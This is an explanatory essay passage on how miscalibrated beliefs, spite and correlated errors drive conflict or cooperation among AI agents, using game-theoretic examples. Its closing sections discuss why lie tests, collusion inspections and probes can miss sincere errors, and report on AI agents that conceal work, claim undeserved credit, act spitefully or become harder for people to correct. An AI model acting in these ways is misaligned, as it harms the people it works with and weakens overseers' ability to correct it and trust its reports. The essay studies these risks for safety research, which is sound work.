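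How Alice's belief about Bob affects her choice depends on whether she gains more from defecting when he cooperates (greed) or when he defects (fear). In the free-rider game the two gains are equal, so she cooperates if her α is at least (2 − g)/g, or 0.11 when g = 1.8, whatever she expects Bob to do. In other games, expecting him to cooperate makes her more willing to cooperate if fear is larger and less willing if greed is larger.

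In one of Hashidate's examples, where fear is larger, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 2. The players' α values are spread evenly between one third and 1. The players all defect if they all expect defection and all cooperate if they all expect cooperation, so either expectation is accurate when everyone holds it. The players are equally altruistic in both cases.

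Full cooperation is the more stable of the two outcomes. If everyone mistakenly expected 10% of the others to cooperate, about 14% would. If they then expected 14%, about 20% would cooperate, and so on until everyone did. The initial optimism would be false, but the agents would make it true by acting on it, much as in Bertrand and colleagues' self-play.

Hashidate then supposes that Alice has a best guess about Bob but worries that it is wrong. She judges each action by its lowest expected payoff across other possible beliefs, with a penalty for beliefs that are further from her best guess. The penalty is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a number θ that represents her confidence. If she worries about what Bob will do, an action is worth

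−θ × log[ Σ p(b) × exp(−u(b)/θ) ]

Here p(b) is her best guess of the probability that Bob takes action b, and u(b) is how much her own action is worth to her if he does. When θ is very large, this is the ordinary expected payoff.

Suppose Alice's α is 0.5 and she correctly believes that 80% of partners cooperate. In the game above, cooperating is worth 1.5 to her if Bob cooperates and −1 if he defects, while defecting is worth 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. With full confidence in her belief, she values cooperating at 1.0 and defecting at 0.8, so she cooperates. With θ = 1, she values cooperating at 0.33 and defecting at 0.70, so she defects. She switches to defecting when θ falls below about 2.5, even though her 80% estimate is correct.

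Hashidate's numerical example is less convincing. It uses a game that gives each player 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Hashidate calculates that cooperation needs a θ of at least 10.28, but uses what the paper describes as an approximation. Under the paper's exact rule, a player who became more pessimistic about its partner would need less altruism to cooperate, because greed is larger than fear in this game.

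The theory is about players with fixed preferences, and no one seems to have measured θ in a trained agent. However, training an agent to guard against the worst case might have the same effect, and the agent could then stop cooperating even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Conditional agreements avoid this problem. A fund that doubts its partner can still offer a conditional donation, because it keeps its money if the other fund doesn't donate.

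### How errors turn into conflict

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers why highly capable AI systems (artificial general intelligences, or AGIs) might fight. Clifton calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred another possible outcome. By this definition, mutual defection in the free-rider game is a costly conflict, and errors that sustain cooperation prevent it.

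Clifton assumes that agents maximize their expected payoff given their beliefs. Even if they know each other's strategies, they can end up in costly conflict for any of four reasons:

- They have private information, for instance about their strength, which they can't or won't reveal.
- They can't commit to a peaceful outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
- They want something that they can't divide, and they can't settle the matter by lottery.
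- They settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists, like two Stag Hunt players who both hunt alone.

Other conflicts happen because agents don't know each other's strategies. Both may aim for a good outcome but misjudge what the other will do. An agent might also refuse to cooperate because it suspects that its partner punishes cooperators, though Clifton considers this implausible.

Private information can cause conflict even if everyone is well calibrated. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 fishing permits, and Alice makes an offer that Bob can accept or fight over. If they fight, Alice gets nothing, and Bob gets 2 permits if he is weak or 4 if he is strong. Only Bob knows which he is. A weak Bob would accept 3 permits, but a strong Bob would fight if offered 3 and accept 5. Alice knows that 80% of people in Bob's position are weak, so she expects to keep an average of 5.6 permits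 if she offers 3, compared with 5 if she offers 5. She therefore offers 3, which leads to a fight one time in five.

Now suppose that only half of Bobs are weak but Alice still believes that 80% are. She offers 3, fights half the time and gets an average of 3.5. If her belief were corrected, she would offer 5 and never fight. To avoid fighting in the first case, she would need to know which type of Bob she was facing. A strong Bob would like to prove his strength, since he would then get 5 instead of 4, but he may be unable to do so without revealing a secret she could use against him. Clifton suggests that he could reveal it if she commits not to exploit it.

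The game of Chicken shows how errors about strategy alone can lead to conflict. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going, which Clifton calls daring. Suppose each gets 0 if both swerve and loses 10 if both dare. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. Daring is then the better choice if the other driver swerves more than 90% of the time.

If Alice and Bob each think there is a 95% chance that the other will swerve, each expects to gain 0.45 by daring and to lose 0.05 by swerving. So both dare, and each loses 10. Each might have learned the 95% figure from training partners who did swerve that often, so both could have been well calibrated before they met.

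The same optimism about a partner would have helped both agents in the Stag Hunt, because the best reply to a cooperative partner in that game is to cooperate, whereas in Chicken it is to take advantage of the partner.

An agent can also benefit from being the only one to make this mistake. Suppose an accurate agent can recognize an overoptimistic one and swerves, and that two accurate agents each swerve 90% of the time, which is an equilibrium. Alice's average payoffs are then:

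| | Bob is accurate | Bob is overoptimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is accurate | −0.1 | −1 |
| Alice is overoptimistic | 1 | −10 |

Owners who choose between accurate and overoptimistic agents are thus playing a game of Chicken themselves. If agents met at random and the more successful type spread, overoptimistic agents would settle at about 11% of the population. Crashes would then happen in about 2% of meetings, compared with 1% if all agents were accurate. Selection can therefore maintain an error that makes the population as a whole worse off.

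Miscalibrated beliefs remain a risk even when agents can make binding commitments. Alice might commit to taking at least 7 permits because she expects Bob to settle for 3, while Bob commits to taking at least 5. They would then fight, although both would have preferred 5 each to fighting. Clifton notes that better commitment technology doesn't solve this, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. It could even increase conflict by encouraging agents to carry out threats. One partial remedy is for agents to also commit to a second bargaining procedure in case their first demands are incompatible.

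### Spite and mistaken rivalry

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic preference for frustrating what others want. Clifton warns, as do Hammond and colleagues, that training could favour spite if it selects agents by their performance relative to opponents.

In the free-rider game with g = 1.8, for example, defecting raises Alice's own payoff by 0.2 but raises her lead over Bob by 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave her lead at zero, so an agent selected on its lead has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation. Such an agent would even give up 1 of its own payoff to reduce Bob's by 3. This incentive weakens in larger groups. If Alice is scored on her lead over the average payoff of three opponents, giving up 1 to reduce one opponent's payoff by 3 lowers that average by only 1, so her lead doesn't change.

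*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) finds a similar pattern in an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer. When selection was strong, spite became rarer as the population grew.

Spite makes an agreement harder to reach. In the dispute over permits, suppose each permit Alice gets bothers Bob as much as losing half a permit of his own. The smallest offer that satisfies Bob then rises from 2 permits to about 4.7 if he is weak, and from 4 to 6 if he is strong.

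Hammond and colleagues note that people often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and that models trained on human data may pick up such biases. An agent with this false belief could reject a good offer just as a spiteful agent would, though better information might lead it to accept.

This complicates attempts to test for spite. *Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor) sets out plans for such tests at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. It proposes to study how prompts, training text and zero-sum rewards affect properties such as spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk and a tendency to punish too harshly. Another question in the agenda is whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive, which matters for anyone trying to protect an agent that trusts others too much.

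Taylor counts a system as preferring an outcome if, in many different contexts, it chooses actions that it believes will make the outcome more likely. A test for vengefulness would therefore have to measure what an agent believed as well as what it did, because an agent that punishes a cooperative partner may be vengeful or may wrongly believe that the partner defected. Taylor also accepts that researchers can't yet simulate high-stakes conflicts well enough to confirm that their measurements predict behaviour in such conflicts.

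Macé and colleagues suggest reducing spite by not selecting agents on relative performance. They consider the objection that less spiteful agents might be easier to exploit, but point out that this could happen only if other agents came to believe that these agents were less spiteful, which Macé and colleagues doubt.

### When a wrong report is sincere

Tests for lying check whether a system says what it believes. A miscalibrated agent can pass them because it sincerely reports a wrong estimate. For example, the fishers who overestimated their stock's growth rate could honestly report that their catch was sustainable, and their catches wouldn't reveal the mistake until the stock collapsed.

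Investigators looking for collusion would have a similar problem. If they inspected the value estimates of coupled learners in the free-rider game, they would see that the learners valued both options equally. There would be no agreement, threat or intention to collude for them to find.

Training an agent to be more honest doesn't correct a miscalibrated belief, because it only makes the agent more likely to report whatever estimate it has. Probes may not help either, because a mistaken agent's network may not contain the correct answer for a probe to recover, whereas a deceptive agent's network might. The overseer has to check the estimates against facts, for example by counting the fish or measuring the returns that follow each action.

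Asking several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five agents has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous harvest. If their errors are independent, a majority will approve it less than 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the chance is still 10%. Hammond and colleagues consider shared errors likely because many agents may run on a few similar underlying models.

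Anderson (2026) raises a related concern in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation. When one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. The behaviour could spread from agent to agent, or many agents could respond in the same way to something in their shared environment. Anderson therefore recommends using different models to monitor agents, ideally models from different families. The review is about misaligned behaviour and doesn't attribute the incidents to false beliefs, but copies of a model probably share estimation errors for similar reasons.

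Anderson also expects different kinds of joint training to carry different risks. Competitive training may produce conflict and exploitation, and agents that learn to resist exploitation may become harder for people to correct. If rewards depend on each agent's contribution to a shared task, agents may claim undeserved credit or hide their work from each other. Agents trained only to cooperate may defer to others too readily, which could spread one agent's mistake to the whole group. If four of the five agents reviewing the harvest follow the first, their vote is no more reliable than the first agent's judgment.
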